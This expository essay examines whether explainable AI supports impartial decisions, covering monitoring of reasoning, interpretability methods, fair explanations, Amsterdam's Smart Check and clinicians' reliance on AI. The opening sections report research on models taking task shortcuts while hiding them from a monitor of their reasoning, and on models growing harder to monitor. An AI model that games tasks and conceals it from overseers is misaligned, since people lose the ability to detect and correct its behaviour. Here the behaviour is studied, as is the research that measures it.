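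According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, so the grader's access to the reasoning probably led the model to mention shortcuts less often.

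This was one small run, and shortcuts in a task are not the same as prejudice in lending, but the same mechanism could operate in a bank's model. If training penalizes the word "mosque" in the reasoning more effectively than it penalizes the mosque's effect on the decision, the model will stop mentioning the mosque but remain just as biased.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling their written reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to keep something out of it. But Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had much stronger control than the others, which nobody knew when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

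By November, the outlook was less favourable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and a team at OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Better basic training and some design changes let models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and later training can give them more control over what they write. The team calls its measures of both abilities imperfect.

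One such design has already caused a dispute. According to Hashim, a press report in September claimed that OpenAI's Astra used "recurrent depth", a technique that allows more computation before the model has to write a note. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping the reasoning interpretable, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*. He said Astra's computation was at most twice as deep as that of GPT-4, a 2023 model.

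Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes rewarding a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. In tests on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, this improved monitorability in every case. For someone like P, though, it is not enough that the reasoning predicts the output. A paragraph that calls P's debts insurmountable predicts a refusal very well, even if the model wrote it because of the mosque.

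### Looking inside the model

If the written reasoning can omit causes, one could look for them in the model's internal numbers. For each piece of text, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. Anyone with a copy of the model can record them, but a single number rarely stands for anything recognisable. Researchers therefore look for *directions*, which are patterns across the whole list that correspond to a concept such as gender or expertise. They often call these directions "features" too, although they are different from the entries on a form.

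The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, gave three small models sentences typical of experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and of beginners. They subtracted the beginners' average activations from the experts' to get a direction e. The expertise score of a new text with activations h is then

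E = h · e / ‖e‖

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for experts and (1, 1) for beginners. The direction would be the difference, (2, 0). A new text with activations (2.5, 4) would score 2.5 along that direction, closer to the experts' average of 3 than to the beginners' average of 1.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that finds directions without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. It learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers then read the texts in which a direction is active and guess a label for it, such as "legal language", which still needs to be tested.

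A score or a label shows only that a pattern goes together with a concept. To test whether the pattern affects the output, researchers intervene on it, much as a tester changes the address on P's form. Fuentes and Mueller added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model was running:

h̃ = h + αe

They used 111 résumés for an IT job. The table shows the percentage of candidates each model would hire.

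| Model | Expertise lowered | No change | Expertise raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

The direction can clearly change hiring decisions, but it may not normally do so in the way its name suggests. A large push may produce activations that never occur in ordinary use, or may alter other things besides expertise, which would break Woodward's conditions for an intervention. Llama also seems to rely on other attributes of the candidates when nobody changes its activations.

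Fuentes and Mueller report that gender, race and socioeconomic status affect the expertise score even where the models' answers don't differ between groups. The evidence for gender and race is weaker than this suggests, since the caption to their main chart describes the differences between those groups as not significant. The effect of income is easier to believe because people who said they had a high income also got answers at a different reading level from people who said they had a low income.

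### Removing race and gender from the activations

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used directions in the models' activations to reduce bias. Simple instructions against discrimination had seemed to work in earlier hiring tests. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to be selective, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between groups. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

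They then found directions for race and gender and neutralised them during the computation. If u is such a direction with length 1, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores along it, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (h · u − m)u

Every candidate now has the same score m in that direction, and everything at right angles to it is unchanged. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%.

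This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, because removing the information largely removed the difference in treatment. It also addresses a problem that deleting the name from a résumé would miss, since the model may infer race from a college. But the result concerns averages over many candidates, so it does not establish which of them received or lost an interview because of race.

### Tracing a circuit

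To explain one output in more detail, researchers look for a *circuit*, a set of internal parts and connections that together produce it. In *patching*, a common method, an engineer could run the model on P's letter and on a copy with a northern address, then transfer one internal value from the second run into the first. If the refusal becomes an approval, that value carries the effect of the address. Repeating this for other parts shows how the effect passes through the network.

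In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used related methods on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one route estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. This was a plausible account of how people add, much like the explanations Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing stockings.

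Such tracing gave the researchers a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then much of the computation remained unexplained. These results date from March 2025, and later tools may do better. But the prompts were short, and a long application letter is a harder case. A lender that has to explain every refusal could not rely on a method with that success rate.

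### More than one circuit can fit

Even a successful search may not give a unique answer. A network could implement the lender's old rule with two internal counters, A and B. Each counts how many conditions the applicant meets, and the network refuses if either count is below two. If someone permanently disables either counter, the other alone reproduces every decision. Two people could therefore find different circuits that each match the network for all possible applicants.

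Patching one part at a time would also mislead them. For P, both counters are at one. Raising only A to two does not change the refusal, because B still triggers it, and raising only B does not change it either. Neither counter seems to matter, although together they produce the refusal. The refusal is overdetermined, as in Q's case, but this time inside the network.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found this kind of ambiguity in real networks small enough to search thoroughly. Many circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, a single circuit had several possible interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal states.

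Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To show that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, change a variable through that translation, and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to models that had random weights and could not do the task at all, so the match in effect came from the translation.

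One reply is to allow only simple translations, such as the straight-line directions Karvonen and Marks used. The proof does not apply to these. But Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction assumes networks store concepts in a simple form, which needs its own evidence. Méloux and colleagues consider another reply, that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. For example, an engineer who wants to reduce a hiring gap can measure whether the gap has shrunk, even if other descriptions of the network also fit.

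Some of the ambiguity is also harmless. For example, it makes no difference to P whether a unit counts the conditions an applicant meets or the ones they fail. But it would matter if one valid circuit included a direction for ethnic origin and another did not, because the lender could then choose which circuit to disclose. Input tests avoid this problem because their results do not depend on how anyone describes the network's internal parts.

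### Evidence about P's refusal

P has good grounds for a complaint if the written reasoning cites P's religion, though Grok's remarks show that a model can mention a factor without relying on it. Reasoning that leaves religion out gives P no information about whether it mattered.

An audit of many applications can show that religion influences the model, but it reveals little about P. Suppose a deterministic model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants when their letters mention a majority religion, and 637 when the same letters mention a minority one. This is the gap found in Claude Sonnet 4. At least 37 of the 400 people refused in the first version would have been approved in the second, so the probability that religion was decisive for a randomly chosen person among the 400 is at least 9%. It could be much higher, because the totals would hide any additional cases offset by applicants who were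 approved only in the first version. The totals also don't identify which people were affected.

Rerunning P's own letter without the sentence about the mosque is more informative if the operator can replay the original run exactly. Otherwise, repeated runs show only how much the sentence raised P's risk of refusal. An internal edit to the same run can also show how the effect passed through the model, as long as the edit changes nothing else.

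All of these tests depend on someone correctly guessing what influenced the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the guessing and found a preference for Spanish speakers that manual tests on the same résumés had missed, but they acknowledge that their method cannot detect an influence that nobody proposes. P's letter has a tone, a length, a spelling of "organisation" and many other properties, any of which might have changed the decision.

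## Can one system be both impartial and explainable?

The lender that refused applicant P could easily fix its rule. In its city, the people who repay are exactly those who have a steady income or no arrears. A rule that approves only these people, and all of them, is shorter than the old one, ignores addresses, and approves 75% of both group X and group Y. It makes no mistakes in either group, so it also passes every other group measure of fairness, and P gets the loan. A rule can therefore be both readable and impartial, at least in an easy case.

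Most real cases are harder. Whether someone repays a loan may depend on dozens of features, and some groups have the favourable ones less often. A rule short enough to read has to leave out most of these features.

### What a shorter rule leaves out

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a score can make it both less accurate and less favourable to a disadvantaged group. In one of their examples, a college stops reading admissions essays. Suppose it has 400 places and 2,000 applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group.

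| Applicants | Would finish the degree | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong marks and strong essay | 90% | 400 | 100 |
| Strong marks only | 60% | 200 | 150 |
| Strong essay only | 40% | 200 | 250 |
| Neither | 20% | 200 | 500 |

The completion rates are the same in both groups, so a college that knows an applicant's marks and essay learns nothing more from the applicant's group. To keep its rule simple, the college ignores the essays and draws lots among the 850 applicants with strong marks. The next table compares this rule with three others.

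| Rule for filling the 400 places | Finish the degree | From the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all with strong marks | 77.6% | 29.4% |
| The same, but disadvantaged applicants who also have strong essays go first | 79.5% | 40% |
| Lottery among all with strong marks and strong essays | 90% | 20% |
| Lottery among advantaged applicants with strong marks | 80% | 0% |

The second rule beats the first on both counts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some such improvement always exists, under these conditions:

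- Group membership makes no difference to an applicant's true quality f once the other features x are known.
- Better features are relatively more common in the advantaged group. If μ is the share of the population with given features and group, then f(x) > f(x′) implies μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D), where A is the advantaged group and D the disadvantaged one. In the example, these ratios fall from 4 to 0.4.
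- No two different sets of applicants have the same average quality by coincidence.
- The simple rule sorts applicants by some features, ignores the rest, and scores everyone in a category at the category's true average. At least one category contains applicants of different quality.

Some other rule is then at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and better on both for some number.

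The winning rule here ranks a disadvantaged applicant with strong marks and a strong essay above an advantaged applicant with the same record. That is not impartial in Gert's sense, since group membership influences who gets in. In this example, no rule that ignores group membership can improve on both of the simple rule's figures. Reading every essay and ignoring group raises the completion rate to 90% but reduces the disadvantaged group's share of places from 29% to 20%. The theorem therefore shows that simplicity conflicts with *equity*, meaning the disadvantaged group's share of places. Equity in this sense is not the same as impartiality. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend allowing rules that use group membership partly because the groups may be, for example, poorer regions, which admissions officers often consider already.

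Their second result is more troubling for impartiality. Among applicants with strong marks, 80% of the advantaged group and 72% of the disadvantaged group would finish the degree. Once the college stops reading essays, it can therefore raise its completion rate by preferring the advantaged group, as the last row of the table shows. It had no reason to do this when it read the essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this incentive arises whenever a rule ignores group membership and lumps together applicants of different quality.

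They see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see a record relied more on race.

Both results are about models that lump different people together, whether or not anyone can read the rule. A neural network that never received the essays would have the same problem. A readable model can also use many features, as additive models do, and may then lump few people together. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say that simplification is only one way to make a model interpretable. A developer who wants a readable model should therefore be careful about which features to drop, and check whether the dropped ones gave some applicants a way to show their strengths.

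### Explanations that serve some groups worse

A developer might instead keep a complex model and explain its outputs afterwards, but the explanations may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose the explanations for a credit model are based on a simpler model that matches its decisions for 95% of 900 majority applicants and 70% of 100 minority applicants. The simpler model matches 92.5% of decisions overall, but the explanations would describe the wrong decision for three in ten minority applicants.

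*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), cites 2020 work by Begley and colleagues as documenting such gaps, with systematically poorer explanations for demographic minorities. One likely cause is that methods such as LIME approximate the model around a given case, and the approximation is worse when few people resemble that case or the model behaves in a complicated way there. This can happen even if the model itself treats the groups alike.

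Explanations can also be more stable for some groups than for others. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, averaged the SHAP and LIME attributions for each person, made small random changes to the person's data, and compared how far the attributions moved in different groups. On a German credit dataset, their disparity score was 0.01 for a model trained on reweighted data and 0.05 for one trained by another fairness method, so the training method can affect how much stability differs between groups. The score does not measure whether explanations are accurate, so software that sent everyone the same false explanation would get a perfect score of zero.

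An accurate explanation can help some people more than others. Two refused applicants might both be told, correctly, that they would have got the loan with a northern address, but this helps only the one who can afford to move. Popoola and Sheppard's survey includes among its requirements for fairness how hard an explanation is to act on and whether people in every group can understand and contest it. They know of no existing measure for whether people in every group can do so.

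Unequal explanations may be an accident, but a developer can also deliberately give a biased model explanations that make it look fair.

### Can explanations be certified as fair?

Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation method that only sees a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. They call this barrier permanent. Their definition of a fair explanation is that people who are alike in everything relevant to the task should get the same range of explanations whatever their group. If E is the explanation, T the task-relevant features and G the group, this means that for every value t

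P(E | T = t, G = X) = P(E | T = t, G = Y)

They then claim that nobody can determine this from observational data without causal assumptions, because each person belongs to only one group and nobody sees the explanation that person would have received in another.

The formula does not support that claim, because it compares explanations given to different real people. An auditor with enough records of T, G and the explanations can therefore estimate both sides directly. For example, the lender's original rule fails the test if only finances are relevant. Among applicants with P's finances (a steady income and some arrears), the lender refuses those who live outside the north, who make up 20% of group X and 70% of group Y. Complete explanations of these refusals mention the address, so people in group Y get such explanations far more often. The auditor needs no causal model for this, but must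 decide whether an address is relevant to lending. If it is, applicants with the same T all get the same explanation and the lender passes.

Popoola and Sheppard also state a stronger requirement, that the explanation a person receives should stay the same if their group changed. Their claim is right if the change of group includes everything that follows from it, such as where the person would live, as in counterfactual fairness, but wrong if only an entry on a form changes.

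The argument that the barrier is permanent has a separate problem. Popoola and Sheppard sketch a proof that, for any such method, a fair and an unfair model can receive the same explanations. But their definition of fairness covers only the explanations, so if the same people get the same explanations under both models, those explanations are fair for both models or for neither. The proof needs a definition of fair reasoning inside the model, which their formula does not provide.

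The proof also assumes that the method examines only some of the possible inputs. This assumption is realistic for a large model, which is a good reason not to accept SHAP values that show no bias as proof of impartiality. It does not hold for a form as short as the lender's, or for an auditor who can inspect the model itself. Popoola and Sheppard accept that scorecards and other interpretable models can meet most of their requirements by design.

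### Showing people a model's bias

The main argument that explainability helps impartiality is that people can find and correct a bias more easily if they can see it. Anyone who reads the lender's original rule will notice the address, while a tester who can't see the rule would first have to think of changing the address.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of explanations meant to convey fairness typically ask people how fair the AI seems, not whether their own decisions become fairer. An explanation can easily make an AI seem fair without making decisions fairer. For example, the lender's letter that mentions P's arrears but not the address might well convince P that the decision was fair, without changing how the lender treats group Y.

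Daish and colleagues therefore measured decisions. They recruited 48 Americans with no special expertise, 12 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and asked them to grant or refuse parole to candidates based on the COMPAS records from Florida. The researchers rebalanced the records so that reoffending was equally common among Black and white candidates, and among men and women. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias and the features that contributed to it. There was no real AI; the researchers set the recommendations to be right half the time and used a random number generator to produce the charts.

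For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between candidates of different races and between male and female candidates. The fifth row of the table shows the average gap expected from a hypothetical unbiased person with a 60% chance of being right about each candidate.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
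| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Accuracy gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 76 | 73 | 65 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that people made significantly fairer decisions with the charts than alone. But participants made four times as many decisions with the charts, and gaps in accuracy between racial groups that arise by chance shrink as the number of decisions grows. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates and gets three of one group and two of the other right has a gap of 25 points, which is almost no evidence of prejudice. The researchers report that they simulated this effect beforehand and found it non-significant. Yet the gaps expected from chance shrink about as fast as the measured ones, so the experiment is weak evidence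 that the charts reduced bias.

A second result has a similar problem. The average share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the charts. But half of the candidates had reoffended and accuracy was 60%, so more than half of all the refusals taken together must have been correct in every condition. The 45% probably comes from averaging over people who each refused only a few candidates.

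The charts did not significantly reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the charts and 57% with them, although the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss. They also found the system significantly harder to use with the charts. When asked how biased the AI was and against whom, they answered correctly 65% and 60% of the time. People might behave differently with a real model, whose advice is usually worth following, and so might professional parole officers.

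### Testing for bias requires the protected data

Charting a real model's bias requires data on who belongs to which group. The lender has no such data, so its staff can read their own rule and still not know that it approves a smaller share of group Y. An organisation that wants to keep ethnic origin out of its decisions therefore has a reason to record it, in a separate file that the model does not use.

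European data protection law makes this difficult because it gives extra protection to *special categories* of personal data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health. The original AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to organisations that use systems built by someone else. The legislators reasoned that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, and that tools outside the high-risk list, such as those that assess permit applications, can also shut groups out of public services.

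Article 4a allows this use only exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary, and under six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
2. The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
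4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

The Commission had proposed a weaker test of necessity, but Parliament and Council raised it to strict necessity, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for that standard in January 2026. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, nevertheless lists the handling of special category data among the safeguards that the new law weakens or complicates.

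The article has applied since the Omnibus came into force in the summer of 2026, but Future of Privacy Forum points out that the extended permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but for systems such as credit scoring this duty starts only in December 2027. Until then, a lender can choose whether to check its model for ethnic bias, and one that suspects an embarrassing result has an incentive not to. Even a lender that wants to check may lack the data, because applicants may refuse to state their ethnic origin, especially to a company they already suspect of discrimination.

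The conditions protect privacy, but some of them make bias harder to monitor. If nobody outside the organisation may see the data, independent researchers cannot directly check the organisation's conclusions. An organisation that deletes the data after correcting a bias must collect it again to check whether the correction lasted. Both problems came up in Amsterdam before Article 4a existed.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

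In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 and wanted to do better. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports followed with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

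Smart Check was meant to select welfare applications for investigation, a job that caseworkers did. A flag did not mean a refusal, and Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, lists several employees who would review a flagged case before anyone decided on it. But an investigation is a burden, because officials can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

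The developers chose an *explainable boosting machine*, an additive model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the developers to use fewer features, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

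The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices. More than half of those cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", compared with about 7% of people whom caseworkers flagged in ordinary practice. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

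| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, among all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against foreigners by the first three measures and against Dutch citizens by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, people with a non-Western nationality fared almost twice as badly as those with a Western one, and men fared worse than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

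The list of 15 features looked neutral, and the bias was not visible in it. The city found the bias by comparing results between groups, using the nationality data it had kept out of the model.

To correct the bias, the developers reweighted the training data. A case with a weight of two affects training as much as two identical cases. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and the label in the data. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally,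 warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding cases that merited investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than foreign ones. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

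Lighthouse Reports thinks the excess of flags came from a cut-off that was too low, which would have been easy to fix. Nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias, though part of it may have been chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a difference of 22% in either direction would arise about 15% of the time without any real bias. If it wrongly flagged 25% of the men, such a difference would arise less than 2% of the time. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, which might have settled the question.

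The accounts also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center writes that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records with the journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how they instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

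Smart Check is good evidence that a readable model with no protected features can still treat groups unequally, and that a correction that works on old applications may fail on new ones. In an interview in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, researcher Hilde Weerts says that discrimination can really be established only after it has happened. But the case does not show that readability caused the failure, because the city never ran an opaque model on the same applications. Such a model would also have learned from the same doubtful labels. A different cut-off, better labels or a longer trial might have produced a system that was both readable and acceptably fair.

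Stopping the pilot did not make the process impartial either. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals, and whose rules nobody can read off a chart. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

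## What do explanations do to professionals' trust and accuracy?

Like Amsterdam's Smart Check, many AI systems in hospitals, courts and banks leave the decision to a person. An explanation might help that person notice when the system's advice is wrong, or it might only make the advice more persuasive. Most experiments on this question have used doctors and other medical staff.

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen of them measured whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI advice. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Ten studies measured the effect of explanations on trust and similar attitudes. Four found an increase, three a decrease and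 three no effect.

Some of this variation is desirable. In two studies, clinicians' trust fell when the explanation accompanied wrong advice, and in two others, explanations led clinicians to accept correct advice more often. But in three studies, clinicians were more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with an explanation. The studies also tested quite different things, because Jackson and colleagues counted as an explanation anything its designers meant to explain, support or clarify the AI's output.

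### Measuring trust and reliance

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, or how far the system influences what the person does. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by comparing people's decisions before and after they see the advice.

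People may rely on advice they do not much trust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. About half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants trusted the wrong ones about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 374 of the 748, even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right.

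For numerical estimates, the usual measure of reliance is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

Suppose a sonographer, who operates an ultrasound scanner, first estimates that a fetus is 200 days old. The model estimates 220 days, and she revises her estimate to 215. The weight of advice is (200 − 215)/(200 − 220) = 0.75, which means she moved three-quarters of the way towards the model's estimate. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

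Whether she should have moved depends on the true age. If the fetus is 216 days old, the model was off by four days and she was off by 16, so her move counts as *appropriate reliance*. If the fetus is 204 days old, the model was less accurate than she was, and her move counts as over-reliance. Ignoring a more accurate model would be under-reliance. These definitions, from Nicolson and colleagues, are lenient because moving even one day towards a better estimate counts as appropriate.

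Diagnoses that are simply right or wrong need a different measure, and researchers often report two percentages. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

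### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, so none of the participants had training in estimating age by eye. Each participant assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw an AI model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate and an explanation in the third.

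The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model had matched to parts of the new one, and marked the matches with heatmaps. The model calculates its estimates from such matches, so the explanation was not post-hoc. But it was incomplete, because the few matches shown made up about 80% of the calculation on average.

| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
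| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence in own estimate, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm", from 1 to 5 | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The model's estimates clearly helped. Average error fell by another 1.4 days when explanations were added, but this difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the changes in trust, weight of advice and appropriate reliance. Confidence rose significantly both when participants were given the estimates and when explanations were added. Some of the second rise may have come from practice, since participants were doing the task for the third time. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

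Individual results also varied widely around the averages. When the explanations were added, three participants' errors fell by about six or seven days, while two participants' errors rose by more than four. Participants who later called the explanations helpful had tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or clinical experience, predicted who would benefit. One participant lost interest in the model's estimates after seeing the explanations and stopped looking at them. Another wrote that proof of an algorithm's accuracy would be "as much explanation as I need".

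With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a larger experiment had a similar result. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report that 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5% of brain scans correctly on their own and 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding saliency maps raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

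### Dermatologists who kept their own view

Professionals can also ignore good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The dermatologists recorded their own judgement on a slider, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but received no explanations. The researchers had simulated the AI and made it wrong on five randomly chosen lesions.

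| | Dermatologist wrong at first, AI right | Dermatologist right at first, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,384 | 569 |
| Changed their answer | 139 (10%) | 82 (14%) |
| Kept their answer | 1,245 (90%) | 487 (86%) |

Relative AI reliance was therefore only 10%, while relative self-reliance was 86%. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 64% to 65%. They would have reached 79% by copying the AI every time.

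The table also suggests that they were poor at telling good advice from bad when they disagreed with the AI, since they changed their answers slightly more often when it was wrong. This may be partly because the scoring counted any rating near the middle of the slider as a wrong answer. Across all cases, however, they moved a little further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice. Dermatologists with more experience relied on the AI less.

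Doctors have also failed to get the full benefit of language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, in which the median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The difference was not significant, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came as a first or a second opinion. But again, the physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

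### Do explanations protect clinicians from bad advice?

Other experiments have found severe automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Küper's dermatologists, who were much harder to sway, did not start with a run of correct advice.

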